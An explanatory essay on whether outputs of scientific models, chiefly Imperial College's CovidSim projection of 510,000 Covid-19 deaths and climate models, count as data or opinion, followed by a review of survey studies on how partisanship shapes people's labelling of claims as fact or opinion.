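# How motivated critics decide whether a model's outputs are data or opinion

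## What a model's output is and where human judgement enters it

A model is a simplified description of part of the world, usually written as equations or computer code, that people run to work out what would follow from given conditions. Epidemic projections, climate simulations, chatbot answers and AI test scores all come from procedures that mix observation with human choices. People can therefore call a result data if they like it, or the opinion of whoever built the procedure if they don't. A motivated critic judges a model by a standard that depends on whether the result is welcome. Telling such a critic from a fair one takes some knowledge of what the model's makers chose and whether those choices could turn out to be wrong.

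On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson released a projection of the Covid-19 epidemic. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) projected that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no control measures and people did not change their behaviour. Britain locked down roughly a week later. The report's wording, "we would predict", encourages readers to take the number as a finding about Britain. But "The fatal mistakes which led to lockdown", an article on The Spectator's *Imperial college london* page, recalled the half-million figure and complained that the response was really steered by "models, bad data and subjective opinion".

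The government did not settle whether the model's outputs were data or opinion. When it posted *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020) in June 2020, it told readers to treat the results as "illustrative outputs under a set of assumptions", not as a forecast. A few lines later, it called the paper the best assessment of the evidence at the time, but said "the author's opinion or conclusion" might have changed since.

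### The vocabulary

Part of the dispute is about terminology. A parameter is a number in the model that modellers set before a run, such as the share of infected people who die. A scenario is a set of conditions they assume, such as schools closing in April while workplaces stay open. The output is what the model calculates from these settings. A projection is an output that holds only if its scenario does, while a prediction is a claim about what will happen, without that condition.

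In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, submitted to Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, Ferguson (2023) drew this line between "what if" and "what will" questions. How many patients intensive care would admit if new restrictions began next month is a what-if question. How many cases there will be in a week is a what-will question. Epidemiologists seldom forecast more than a few weeks ahead, because policy and behaviour change and because epidemics, like the weather, are hard to predict far in advance. By this test the figure of 510,000 deaths is a projection, though its authors repeatedly used the word "predict". It answers a what-if question about a scenario they themselves called unlikely, so a lower toll under lockdown does not by itself refute it.

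Data, in the ordinary sense, are the recorded results of observation or measurement, and people dispute whether simulated values qualify. Evidence is a wider term for anything that gives a reason to raise or lower confidence in a claim. A statement of fact is a claim that objective evidence could prove or disprove, so it can be false. A statement of opinion rests on the speaker's values or preferences, and evidence cannot settle it.

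Expert judgement means a specialist's reasoned estimate. If evidence can support or contradict the estimate, it is not an opinion in the stricter sense, though people often call it one, as when a patient asks for a second opinion. For example, a doctor who says that patients of a certain kind have an even chance of survival has made a claim that can be checked against the records of enough such patients.

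### Inside CovidSim

Ferguson told the inquiry that his team built several models during the pandemic, not a single "Imperial Model". *Report 9* used CovidSim, an individual-based model, which tracks each simulated person separately. The team adapted CovidSim from older code for pandemic influenza.

At the start of a run, the program divides Great Britain into one-kilometre squares and fills them with simulated people whose ages and households match the census. It assigns each person a school, university or workplace, using records of class sizes, workplace sizes and commuting distances to set how big those places are and how far people travel to them. An infectious person can pass the virus on at home, at school or work, or in the wider community, where people are less likely to meet the farther apart they are. Infected people go through an incubation period of about five days and may then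 develop symptoms, enter hospital, need intensive care or die, with odds that rise steeply with age. The program adds up the infections, occupied beds and deaths day by day, and these totals are its outputs. Chance decides who catches the virus and how each infection progresses, so no two runs agree exactly. The philosopher Nguyen (2024) notes in *Confidence in Covid-19 models* that the published curves seem to average ten runs.

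One number matters more than most. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Ferguson and colleagues took it to be 2.4 and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. In the simplest textbook epidemic, where everybody mixes evenly with everybody else, the fraction z of the population that ever catches the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z),

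which for an R0 of 2.4 gives about 88 per cent. CovidSim, with its households and distances, gave 81 per cent. Multiply that by the infection fatality ratio the team used (the share of infected people who die, 0.9 per cent) and by a population of some 65 million, and the answer is about 474,000 deaths, within a tenth of what the full simulation returned. Most of the headline figure follows from two inputs. A sceptic could have argued about those two without ever opening the code.

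The inputs came from very different places:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Ages, household sizes, commuting distances | As recorded | Census and other records |
| R0 | 2.4 (2.0 to 2.6 explored) | Fits to the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan |
| Infection fatality ratio | 0.9% (0.4% to 1.4%) | Estimate from Chinese cases, adjusted to British ages |
| Contacts within schools | Double those elsewhere | A setting that reproduces children's infection rates in past influenza pandemics |
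| Arrival of infections from abroad | From early January, doubling every 5 days | A rate that reproduces deaths up to 14 March |
| Extra infectiousness of people with symptoms | 50% | Assumption |
| Deaths among critical-care patients | 50% | "Expert clinical opinion" |
| Households complying with case isolation | 70% | Assumption |
| Households complying with home quarantine | 50% | Assumption |

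The rows run from measurements at the top to assumptions at the bottom. The broad middle holds numbers inferred from observations of something else, including the fatality ratio. That ratio comes from data on Chinese patients, and applying the data to all infections requires estimating how many went unrecorded.

The projected 510,000 deaths do not depend on the input that looks most like opinion, the clinicians' estimate that half of critical-care patients die. In the model, 4.4 per cent of infected people enter hospital, 30 per cent of those need critical care, and half of these die, which makes 0.66 per cent of everyone infected. The team then set deaths among the remaining hospital patients so that the total came to 0.9 per cent. Had the clinicians put critical-care deaths at 40 per cent, the model would have assigned more deaths to other wards and the total would have been the same. The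 30 per cent figure did affect the projected demand for intensive-care beds, on which the team based most of its advice. That figure came from early reports from the UK, China and Italy, which the team received by personal communication. Earlier planning had assumed half that demand for beds.

People who saw only the headline figure of 510,000 deaths could not tell how much it depended on the values chosen for R0 and the fatality ratio. Across the four values of R0, the unmitigated total runs from 410,000 to 550,000. The total varies far more with the fatality ratio, from roughly 230,000 to 790,000 if deaths are scaled in proportion to the ratio's stated range of 0.4 to 1.4 per cent. Ferguson and colleagues did find that the relative effectiveness of the policies changed little for fatality ratios between 0.25 and 1 per cent, which may have been enough for choosing a policy.

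Assumptions about compliance do not affect the 510,000 figure either, since that scenario has no measures to comply with, but they do affect the others. Isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing the over-70s would roughly halve deaths, to about 250,000. Adding distancing for everyone and closing schools and universities, with both measures switched on and off as intensive-care cases rose and fell, reduced the two-year total to between 8,700 and 39,000 at an R0 of 2.4, depending on how early the measures were switched on. These lower figures depend much more on guesses about how people behave. CovidSim takes 940 inputs, many of them unused in a Covid-19 run, and two of the three that most affect deaths under such policies describe behaviour: how much distancing reduces people's contacts, and how soon sick people begin to isolate.

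Deciding what to leave out of a model is also a judgement. CovidSim had no care homes until May 2020. Nguyen points out that it also didn't represent mask-wearing or essential workers who had to keep going out. The estimate of 510,000 deaths excludes the extra deaths that would follow once hospitals filled up, which would raise it, and the precautions that frightened people take unprompted, which would lower it. Some omissions have a good reason. Ferguson argues that a model that distinguished droplets from finer aerosols would need parameters that nobody can yet estimate reliably, and that a cruder model with usable numbers may serve better.

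The table's rows on school contacts and arrivals from abroad are examples of tuning, which means adjusting a model's uncertain parameters so that its results match chosen observations. Epidemiologists prefer to take each parameter from an independent study. Where no study exists, Ferguson explains, they fit the model to surveillance data and keep the values that best reproduce the epidemic so far. The team introduced formal fitting of this kind for CovidSim only after *Report 9*. Tuning constrains the modellers' guesses, but the observations used for it cannot also test the model. If modellers tune a model to deaths, they need other data to test it, and such data are hard to find because no two epidemics are alike. The British government's modelling committee, SPI-M-O, relied mainly on a substitute for such tests, which was to put the same question to at least two independent groups, usually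 three or more, and compare their answers.

### A climate model, briefly

A climate model rests on firmer theory. Its core is the laws of conservation of energy, mass and momentum, which the modelling team did not choose. The program divides the atmosphere and the ocean into boxes, often around a hundred kilometres wide, and computes step by step how heat, air and water move between them.

Human judgement enters through the way the model represents clouds. A single cloud is far smaller than a box, so the program cannot simulate it, but clouds greatly affect the result because they reflect sunlight and trap heat. Modellers therefore write an approximate formula that estimates the cloud in a box from its average humidity and temperature. Such formulas contain numbers that observations constrain only loosely, such as the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain.

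Modelling groups often adjust a climate model's cloud settings until the simulated Earth absorbs about as much sunlight, and gives off about as much heat, as satellites measure. Choosing to match this energy budget rather than another target is a judgement, since a setting that improves it may make the simulated rainfall less accurate somewhere. A projection, such as a temperature series to 2100, also depends on a scenario for greenhouse-gas emissions, which can't be derived from the laws of physics.

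### Are simulation results data?

The usual argument against counting a model's outputs as data is that a simulation never physically interacts with its subject. The epidemic model CovidSim had no contact with the epidemic it simulated, unlike a thermometer, which sits in the air it measures.

Lusk (2015), in *Computer simulation and the features of novel empirical data*, argues that rejecting all simulation outputs as empirical data because simulations lack contact with their targets would mean rejecting a good deal of ordinary measurement too. He takes data to be values of variables, and counts a measured value as empirical if it is informative about the thing in question. Contact alone does not make a value informative. A device that emits random numbers whenever it gets wet can be in contact with a lake, but its numbers are no guide to the lake's depth. Some measurements also require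 inference. A mercury thermometer registers the height of a column, and a printed scale converts that height into temperature. Someone who dates a tree counts rings and infers years. The results are still empirical as long as the assumptions behind the inference fit the situation, and Lusk argues that some simulations can meet the same standard.

An early estimate by the Imperial team was close to a measurement. In January 2020, when China had reported 41 cases in Wuhan, the team took the three cases detected in other countries and divided by the probability that an infected resident would have flown abroad, which they worked out from passenger numbers and the city's population. Ferguson recounts that this gave about 1,700 cases, with a range from 400 to 4,500. The team was using a count to infer a number that really existed. Their later projection of 510,000 deaths also drew on data from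 real patients and households, but it describes an epidemic that Britain did not let happen, and it is hard to see how any chain of inference could make it a measurement.

In *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, Parker (2020) argues that a simulation result can be higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. For example, when a pathologist tells a patient who cannot read a biopsy that the tumour is benign, the pathologist's word is evidence that medical evidence exists. If the pathologist is reliable, it is therefore also evidence that the tumour is benign. On Parker's account, a simulation result similarly indicates that somebody has already collected evidence bearing on the question and put it into the equations or the starting values.

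One of the two accounts of evidence that Parker tries out is Bayesian. A result e is evidence for a hypothesis h, for a given person, if learning e ought to raise the probability she gives to h. By Bayes' theorem,

P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e),

that happens when e is more probable given h than it is overall. So a person who knows that a forecasting system usually gets tomorrow's temperature right to within a few degrees has reason to expect about 22 °C when the system returns 22. A person with no grounds for trusting the system has no such reason.

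On this view, CovidSim's projection of 510,000 deaths could be no better than the estimates of R0 and the fatality ratio that went into it, and a minister would have learned more from it than an epidemiologist who already had those estimates would. Nor could the projection be checked against events, as a weather forecast can, because the epidemic without countermeasures that it described was not going to happen. Confidence in it had to come from its inputs and from its agreement with other models.

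Lehtinen and Raerinne (2023), in *Simulated Data in Empirical Science*, define simulated data as data from a procedure that mimics a particular system, a range of systems, the process that generates a dataset, or an existing dataset. Measurements that a computer processes without mimicking anything remain empirical data. The label "simulated" does not indicate quality. Their climate example is reanalysis, which reconstructs the past state of the climate. The raw records have gaps and biases, so scientists feed them through a physical model that fills the gaps and corrects the biases. The simulated values then replace the raw ones as the best description available. Researchers can also use simulated data to check whether a statistical technique recovers true values that they set themselves. Ferguson lists this among the checks on code that fits epidemic models.

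A critic who demands real data in place of models would therefore have to reject much of what is usually accepted as data. Ferguson observes that even a linear regression often embeds assumptions just as much as an epidemic simulation does. The R figure that the British government released every week was an estimate from several models, and it usually described transmission two or three weeks earlier. "Simulated data" seems the fairest name for CovidSim's estimate of 510,000 deaths, but the name doesn't settle the important question of how well CovidSim mimics an epidemic.

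### "Opinions embedded in mathematics"

The sceptics' best line comes from *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and critic of algorithms: "Models are opinions embedded in mathematics." One of her examples is her mental model for feeding her family. When she rules out serving Pop-Tarts at every meal, she imposes her own values on the model. She is surely right about meals, because a rule about what children should eat rests partly on what a parent wants for them, and no measurement could show that desire to be false.

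The R0 of 2.4 is a different sort of choice because, unlike a preference, it can be wrong. The Imperial team picked it, and others might have picked 2.2, but the virus spread at a rate that didn't depend on what anyone wanted. Another of the team's assumptions did get checked, and it was wrong. In early March 2020 they assumed that about two-thirds of infections were being missed at UK borders, close to the share they had estimated in February for cases leaving Wuhan. The true share was closer to 90 per cent, according to Imperial College London's *Neil Ferguson talks modelling, lockdown and scientific advice with MPs*.

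If evidence could show that a choice in a model is mistaken, the choice is an assumption of fact, however weakly supported. In March 2020, a critic could fairly object that nobody knew whether half of households would comply with a quarantine, and better evidence would answer that objection. But it would be wrong to call the assumption an opinion, because that implies evidence couldn't settle it.

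O'Neil's line does apply to parts of *Report 9*, mostly outside the 510,000 figure. The team counted deaths and hospital beds but not lost schooling or income. They described their assumptions about the effect of each measure as largely pessimistic, which makes sense if one thinks that underestimating the epidemic is the worse mistake. They set aside the ethical and economic implications, then concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". That conclusion is easy to share, because projected demand for intensive care was at least eight times capacity under even the best of the milder plans. But it depends on a judgement about which losses are worth accepting as well as on CovidSim's output, and a reader could accept every number in the paper and disagree. Ferguson told the inquiry that scientists who advise governments should not campaign for particular policies,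 since they have no more democratic right to decide them than any other citizen.

### What the modellers themselves believe

Even if R0, the fatality ratio and the compliance rates had all been exactly right, CovidSim could still have been wrong, because its simulated Britain differs from the real one. Nguyen calls this model uncertainty. He complains that the Imperial authors explored uncertainty about parameters and scenarios but neglected model uncertainty, reporting what happened to simulated people as though it would happen to people in Britain. He says they risked confusing the map with the territory. The caveat on the government's web page does not satisfy him, because a minister who learns that the outputs are uncertain still does not know by how much or in which direction.

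His remedy is for modellers to report what they themselves expect to happen, and why, alongside the model's output. He takes the method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, which grades its findings on two scales. Likelihood is a probability put into words, so that "likely" means at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90. Confidence runs from very low to very high and reflects how good and how consistent the evidence is.

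In its fifth assessment, the IPCC used human judgement to decide how much confidence to place in its models' projections. For a high-emissions scenario, the models gave a range of warming by 2081–2100 of 2.6 to 4.8 °C above the 1986–2005 average, and a model run had a 90 per cent chance of falling inside that range. Taken at face value, the range was "very likely". The IPCC kept the range but called it only "likely", meaning a probability of 66 per cent or more, because climate models share biases and simplifications that make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

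Under this approach, the estimate of 410,000 to 550,000 deaths would have come with a confidence grade, perhaps a wider range, and the reasons for both. Nguyen grants that epidemiologists in March 2020 had far less time than climate assessors do. But he replies that the exercise needs no new data or computing, only a frank account of limits that the team presumably already knew from years of work on influenza. SPI-M-O did part of this on the same day. It drew on four papers, including *Report 9*, and summarized them in terms such as "very unlikely" and "likely" instead of exact figures. Its members did not explain how they had got from four models to one view.

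An obvious worry is that adjusting a model's output by judgement lets in opinion. Anyone who runs CovidSim with the same settings and random seeds should get the same number. But if an epidemiologist then lowers a probability from 95 per cent to 80 because she knows the model's weaknesses, a colleague with the same task might have lowered it only to 85.

Nguyen replies that repeatability is only one kind of objectivity, and that a number can be repeatable and wrong. The modellers' choices shaped the raw output before anyone adjusted it, and those choices are harder to see than the later adjustments. When experts adjust the output openly and give reasons, outsiders can judge how far the experts' values influenced the adjustment. It also helps if many people with different outlooks have to agree on it, and the Imperial paper had 31 authors. Statistical procedures can do some of the adjusting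 automatically by comparing past outputs with observations. But they need data that nobody had in mid-March 2020, and somebody still has to choose the starting probabilities.

This is a good answer to an honest doubter. An expert who calls an outcome "likely" makes a claim about the world, and over many such claims anyone can count how often the expert was right. But a motivated critic can easily quote an openly stated adjustment as proof that the scientists made the number up. Nguyen argues that such adjustments are legitimate, but experiments and surveys are needed to find out whether announcing them wins or loses trust.

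Leaving the uncertainty out can mislead in the other direction. In the summary of its report on government decision-making, the Covid inquiry wrote that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown about a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or some 23,000. The figure came from a later Imperial analysis, not the March 2020 projection. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, that "established" overstated the confidence anyone could have in the result. The summary had also misdescribed the scenario. It mentioned only an earlier lockdown, but the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that the word was "too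 definitive". He also pointed out that the body of the report had called the figure an estimate and had used the words "could have".

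## How people sort claims into fact and opinion

A statement of fact can be false, so people should be able to label one correctly without knowing whether it is true. In surveys they often mislabel claims, tending to call a claim factual when they agree with it and an opinion when they don't. Since 2018, several research teams have measured how strong this tendency is and argued over how much of it is sincere. None asked about a model's output, but one of the statements they used was a prediction, and most people in both main American parties called it an opinion.

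### The Pew survey

Most of this research builds on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,035 American adults in early 2018, reported in *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues, 2018). Each person read twelve short statements, laid out like quotations from news stories. Five were true statements of fact, such as "President Barack Obama was born in the United States". Five were opinions, such as "Abortion should be legal in most cases". The researchers called the other two borderline, because evidence is relevant to them but can't settle them.

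The researchers asked people to classify each statement as factual or as an opinion, regardless of how much they knew about the topic. The wording of the two choices reminded people that they could call a statement factual even if they thought it inaccurate, and an opinion even if they disagreed with it. The researchers added these reminders after small trial runs in which the only choices were "fact" and "opinion" and some people mistook the exercise for a quiz or a poll of their own views.

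About 72 per cent of people labelled at least three of the five facts correctly, and 78 per cent did so for the opinions. Someone guessing at random would do that half the time. Only 26 per cent labelled all five facts correctly.

Members of both parties were more likely to call a claim factual when it favoured their own side. Among Democrats, 89 per cent called Obama's birthplace a matter of fact, compared with 63 per cent of Republicans. Republicans did better, by 63 per cent to 54, on the claim that the main federal pension and health programmes take up the largest part of the budget. People also mistook opinions for facts more often when the opinions suited their side. Half of Republicans, but only 19 per cent of Democrats, said it was a factual statement that immigrants in the country illegally are "a very big problem". Democrats were more likely to call it factual that a $15 minimum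 wage is essential to the economy's health, by 37 per cent to 17. Mitchell and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank the parties, because the facts that favoured the left may have been more provocative than those that favoured the right.

People then said whether each statement they had called factual was accurate, and whether they agreed with each one they had called an opinion. Of those who called Obama's birthplace an opinion, 73 per cent disagreed with the statement. Most people who mislabelled three of the other four facts disagreed with them too, and on the fifth, about health care costs, they split evenly. Combining the two answers makes it possible to compare people who accepted a statement (by calling it accurate or agreeing with it) with people who rejected it:

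| Statement | Pew's category | Called it an opinion, among those who accepted it | Called it an opinion, among those who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in the US | Fact | 7% | 65% |
| US health care costs per person are the developed world's highest | Fact | 14% | 64% |
| Pension and health programmes are the largest part of the budget | Fact | 16% | 61% |
| Immigrants in the US illegally have some constitutional rights | Fact | 22% | 75% |
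| Democracy is the greatest form of government | Opinion | 64% | 89% |
| Abortion should be legal in most cases | Opinion | 72% | 94% |
| Extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism | Borderline | 66% | 90% |
| Voter fraud has undermined US election results | Borderline | 43% | 89% |

These shares come from rounded percentages, so they could be off by a point or so. Most people who rejected a true statement of fact called it an opinion, while few of those who accepted it did. About two-thirds of people who doubted that Obama was born in the United States called the statement an opinion, even though they could have called it factual and inaccurate. They chose the label before they gave their view of the claim, but choosing "opinion" is unlikely to have changed many people's beliefs about where Obama was born.

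Some people may use "opinion" to mean a claim they think is wrong. In other trial runs, Mitchell and colleagues offered three answers: an accurate fact, an inaccurate fact, or an opinion. With these choices, people were less inclined to call a claim they disbelieved an opinion. The researchers dropped this version because two of the three answers were kinds of fact, which made people choose "opinion" much less often overall. The trials had between 76 and 232 participants each, so their results are suggestive at best.

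Naming a news outlet as the source made little difference to how people sorted statements. In a second set of eight statements, a quarter of the sample saw no source, while the rest saw each statement attributed at random to the *New York Times*, Fox News or *USA Today*. With no outlet named, Republicans and Democrats each labelled the three facts correctly 74 per cent of the time. With Fox named, Republicans did so 77 per cent of the time and Democrats 69 per cent. The other two names changed almost nothing, and no outlet affected how either party labelled opinions. These results don't show that people ignore who built a model, because a news outlet mostly passes on other people's claims, whereas a modelling team makes its own.

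### Partisan and non-partisan mistakes

People can mislabel a claim because of bias or confusion. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, separated the two with a survey of 2,500 Americans that the polling company YouGov conducted in March 2019. They reused Pew's five facts and five opinions and added the opinion that "Diversity helps make America great" and the claim that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old, which is false but still a statement of fact.

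Six of the twelve statements suited Democrats and six suited Republicans, and each six contained three facts and three opinions. A Democrat who called everything that suited Democrats a fact, and everything else an opinion, would therefore get six right and six wrong. Someone guessing would score about the same. But all twelve of the Democrat's answers would favour one party, and the guesser's would not. Mettler and Mondak gave each person an accuracy score,

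accuracy = (correct answers − wrong answers) / 12,

and set it to zero for anyone with six or fewer correct. They gave a score for partisan error to people with seven or more answers that favoured their own party, rising to 1 if all twelve did. Whatever remained they counted as non-partisan error.

By this measure, 45.7 per cent of people did no better than chance. On average, accuracy made up 26.9 per cent of the total, partisan error 28.5 per cent and non-partisan error 44.6 per cent. Guessing inflates the figures for accuracy and partisan error a little, but both are more than double the average of about 11 per cent that twelve coin tosses would give.

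People who knew more about civics and current events, had more education or scored higher on cognitive ability sorted claims more accurately. Nearly all of that advantage came from fewer non-partisan errors. Partisan error hardly varied with these traits, though it rose slightly with knowledge of civics and current events.

The likely reason is that the two kinds of mistake have different causes. Somebody who guesses, or who thinks "factual" means "true", will do better after learning what the words mean and what sort of records exist. Favouring one's own side requires knowing which side a claim helps. Only someone who has heard of the dispute over Obama's birth certificate, for example, could have a partisan reason to mislabel a claim about his birthplace. Political knowledge would then make people better at the task but also give them more opportunities to be biased. However, the more warmly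 people rated their own party's leaders compared with the other party's, the more often they mislabelled claims that helped their own side as facts and claims that helped the other side as opinions.

If the same holds for models, explaining how a projection works should help confused people more than hostile ones.

Only 26 per cent of people called the statement about the Earth's age a statement of fact, the worst result of the twelve statements. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the others thought people who believe it are wrong but entitled to their opinion. This attitude is tolerant, but it makes errors hard to correct. They give the example of a person who says unemployment is 10.5 per cent, sees official figures of 3.7 per cent, and replies that everyone can agree to disagree.

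All these scores depend on the researchers' own labels, some of which are debatable. Pew labelled as fact the statement that the Islamic State group lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017, and a critic objected that people can differ over what is significant. Mettler and Mondak concede that they would now call the statement borderline, though they kept it as a fact because the group had lost 95 per cent of its territory by the end of that year. The distinction itself may also be unsound. Hutchins and Kelley (2023) say in *Fact and Opinion* that the few philosophers who have written about it have tended to dismiss it as ill-founded.

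### Agreement on its own scale

Pew's question made people choose one label, but a claim can seem partly fact and partly opinion. Brotherton and Son (2021), in *Metacognitive Labeling of Contentious Claims*, had people rate the two separately. In their first study, 211 students at Barnard College in New York used seven-point scales to rate how far each of fifty everyday claims was a fact, how far it was an opinion, and how far they agreed with it. The claims included "Smoking causes lung cancer" and "Swearing is bad".

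In the second study, 146 students used five-point scales to rate political claims on ten topics. The claims included conspiracy theories as well as facts and opinions. This time the instructions explained that a factual statement can be false. For example, the claim that the Hudson is the world's longest river is false but still factual, because anyone can check it, while the claim that it is the most beautiful is an opinion.

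The table gives the correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship:

| Pair of ratings | Study 1, everyday claims | Study 2, facts | Study 2, opinions | Study 2, conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact and agreement | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Opinion and agreement | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.12 |
| Fact and opinion | −0.52 | −0.76 | −0.82 | −0.81 |

The 0.52 figure probably overstates the bias. Students in the first study may have taken "fact" to mean "true", which would have made their ratings of fact and agreement rise and fall together. The claims also differed in how well established they were, so even an unbiased student would rate the link between smoking and cancer higher on both scales than the claim that supermodels are the most beautiful people in the world.

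In the second study, which gave clearer instructions, the correlation fell to about 0.3. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two ratings have in common, so even the 0.35 for facts amounts to only about 12 per cent. Agreement influenced the labels only slightly, and the students generally told facts from opinions correctly.

Brotherton and Son also found that students more readily classified claims they agreed with as opinions than claims they disagreed with as facts. Pew found a similar pattern. Most people who thought democracy was the greatest form of government called that an opinion, but only about a third of those who doubted the statement that Obama was born in the United States called it factual. People seem to find it easier to admit that their own view is an opinion than to grant that evidence could settle a claim they reject.

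The participants were psychology students, around nine in ten of them women. In the second study, 78 per cent called themselves liberal, 4 per cent moderately conservative and none strongly conservative. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether conservatives behave the same way, and Brotherton and Son describe them as preliminary.

### How much of the gap is sincere

Someone who calls Obama's birthplace a matter of opinion may know that a birth certificate could settle it. Survey researchers call it expressive responding when people use an answer to signal a loyalty or attitude instead of reporting what they believe. If Pew's respondents were doing that, the gaps between the parties are weaker evidence of how people think than they appear to be.

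Graham and Yair, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, tested this in four online experiments with 10,614 people, two in the United States in 2021 and two in Israel in 2022. People who can only label a claim as fact or opinion might use the label to express what they think of the claim. Graham and Yair compare them to diners at a restaurant with excellent food and terrible service. If the diners can rate only the food, some will mark it down because of the waiter. Their food ratings become more reliable if they can rate the service first.

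One group in each experiment therefore only labelled statements as fact or opinion. The other group first said whether they agreed with a statement or thought it accurate, then labelled it. The American statements included a claim about Obama's birthplace and the claim that the Earth is warmer than it was a century ago. The Israeli statements included a claim about the number of rockets fired from Gaza. The researchers compared Republicans with Democrats, and supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc with supporters of the coalition then in power.

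The gap between opponents shrank in all four experiments, and the change was statistically significant in three. Graham and Yair estimate that expressive responding had inflated the gap by about 50 to 60 per cent in the United States and about 30 per cent in Israel. They also expected people to label the statements more accurately once they could voice their views separately, but accuracy did not improve significantly, and in Israel it sometimes got worse.

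Their explanation is that expressive answers hide both knowledge and ignorance. An answer hides knowledge when someone knows the right label but gives the wrong one to make a point, like a Republican who realises that Obama's birthplace is a matter of fact but calls it an opinion. An answer hides ignorance when someone gives the right label for the wrong reason, like a Republican who calls "Abortion should be legal in most cases" an opinion only because he objects to it.

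A hypothetical example based on Pew's figures shows how the two cancel out. Out of 100 Republicans, 63 correctly called Obama's birthplace factual and 87 correctly called the abortion statement an opinion. Suppose they could all first say what they thought of each claim. Ten who had mislabelled the birthplace now call it factual, which raises the Republican figure to 73 and cuts the gap with Democrats from 26 points to 16. Ten who had called the abortion statement an opinion only as a way of rejecting it no longer need to, and they call it factual. This lowers the Republican figure from 87 to 77, much closer to the Democrats' 74. Both gaps have narrowed, but the Republicans have still given 150 correct answers in total.

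This is the best reason not to take Pew's party gaps at face value. Still, a good part of the gap remained, especially in Israel, and the part that disappeared may also have been sincere. Someone who took "factual" to mean "true" would learn from the extra question that truth was a separate matter, and would then label the next claim differently. The experiments can't easily distinguish this person from someone who was signalling. In Brotherton and Son's second study, the link between agreement and labels remained even though the agreement scale came before the other two, much as in Graham and Yair's design.

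Earlier work had raised the same doubt about factual questions. Supporters of an American president's party tend to report a healthier economy than opponents do. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna tested whether partisans give answers that flatter their party even when they know better. They varied people's incentives to be accurate, including with money, and concluded, in a passage that the Australian magazine Inside Story quotes, that many partisans treat factual questions as opinion questions unless motivated to do otherwise.

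Other researchers think that partisans mostly mean what they say. Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, reports on a study in which disagreements about political facts looked like real differences in belief. Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, reviewed the evidence for insincerity and questioned its extent. Graham has since found a case that supports their view. He offered some people $2 for correctly guessing an economic figure that was not yet public, and expressive responding did not explain the partisan difference, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. He says of such survey effects that "none of these phenomena are all-or-nothing" in *How partisanship is making polling Americans more complicated*, a page from IDDP, a research institute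 at George Washington University.

These other studies concern what people believe about the facts, while Graham and Yair's experiments directly address how people label claims as fact or opinion. Their method also suggests a way to handle a critic who calls a projection "just an opinion". He may only mean that the number is wrong, or that he dislikes its implications. If he has the chance to say so before he is asked whether evidence could ever show the number to be right or wrong, his answer to that question will be more informative.

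### Where predictions fall

One of Pew's borderline statements was that applying additional scrutiny to Muslim Americans "would not reduce terrorism in the U.S." Overall, 74 per cent of people called it an opinion, including 82 per cent of Republicans and 67 per cent of Democrats. The claim suits the left, so the 15-point party difference fits the usual pattern. But most Democrats still called it an opinion, as did about two-thirds of the people who accepted the claim. On that measure, the prediction is much more like "Democracy is the greatest form of government" than any of the factual statements.

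Ratings on a finer scale show the same pattern. In *Antecedents to and Consequences of Claim Objectivity*, Mirny (2023) had 734 attentive online participants rate Pew's statements from 1 (subjective) to 6 (objective), or on similar scales. Average ratings ranged from 4.72 to 5.58 for the facts and from 2.40 to 3.30 for the opinions. The prediction about terrorism averaged 3.08.

Mitchell and colleagues classed the statement as borderline because nobody yet knows what such a policy would do in the United States. The Imperial team's figure of 510,000 deaths is the same kind of claim, because it is an estimate of what would follow from a policy that Britain did not adopt. Neither claim is strictly an opinion, but both are hard to check, and the public seems to treat hard-to-check claims as opinions. Researchers sometimes do too. Pew classed the claim about the $15 minimum wage as an opinion,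 and Brotherton and Son did the same with "Climate change is an existential threat", although both statements include a prediction as well as a value judgement.

Projections may therefore start at a disadvantage with everyone, including people who welcome the result. This is a guess based on one statement about a charged subject, and the statement didn't include a number, method or modeller. A projection with a curve and a university's name might look more like a finding. No study here presented the same figure as a measurement, a model's output and an expert's estimate, then compared how people classified it under each label.

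Politics can strongly affect whether people classify a claim as fact or opinion. Another borderline statement, from Pew's second set, was that recent tax cuts had benefited the wealthiest Americans more than others. When no news outlet was named, 75 per cent of Democrats called it factual, compared with 26 per cent of Republicans. That gap of 49 points is wider than any in the first set. The statement may also be the closest thing in these surveys to a model's output, because the main tax law had been in force for only about two months and claims about who gained from it relied heavily on estimates. But people don't always classify claims as their politics would suggest. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats, by 71 per cent to 64, to call the claim about voter fraud an opinion, although voter fraud is a more common complaint on the right.

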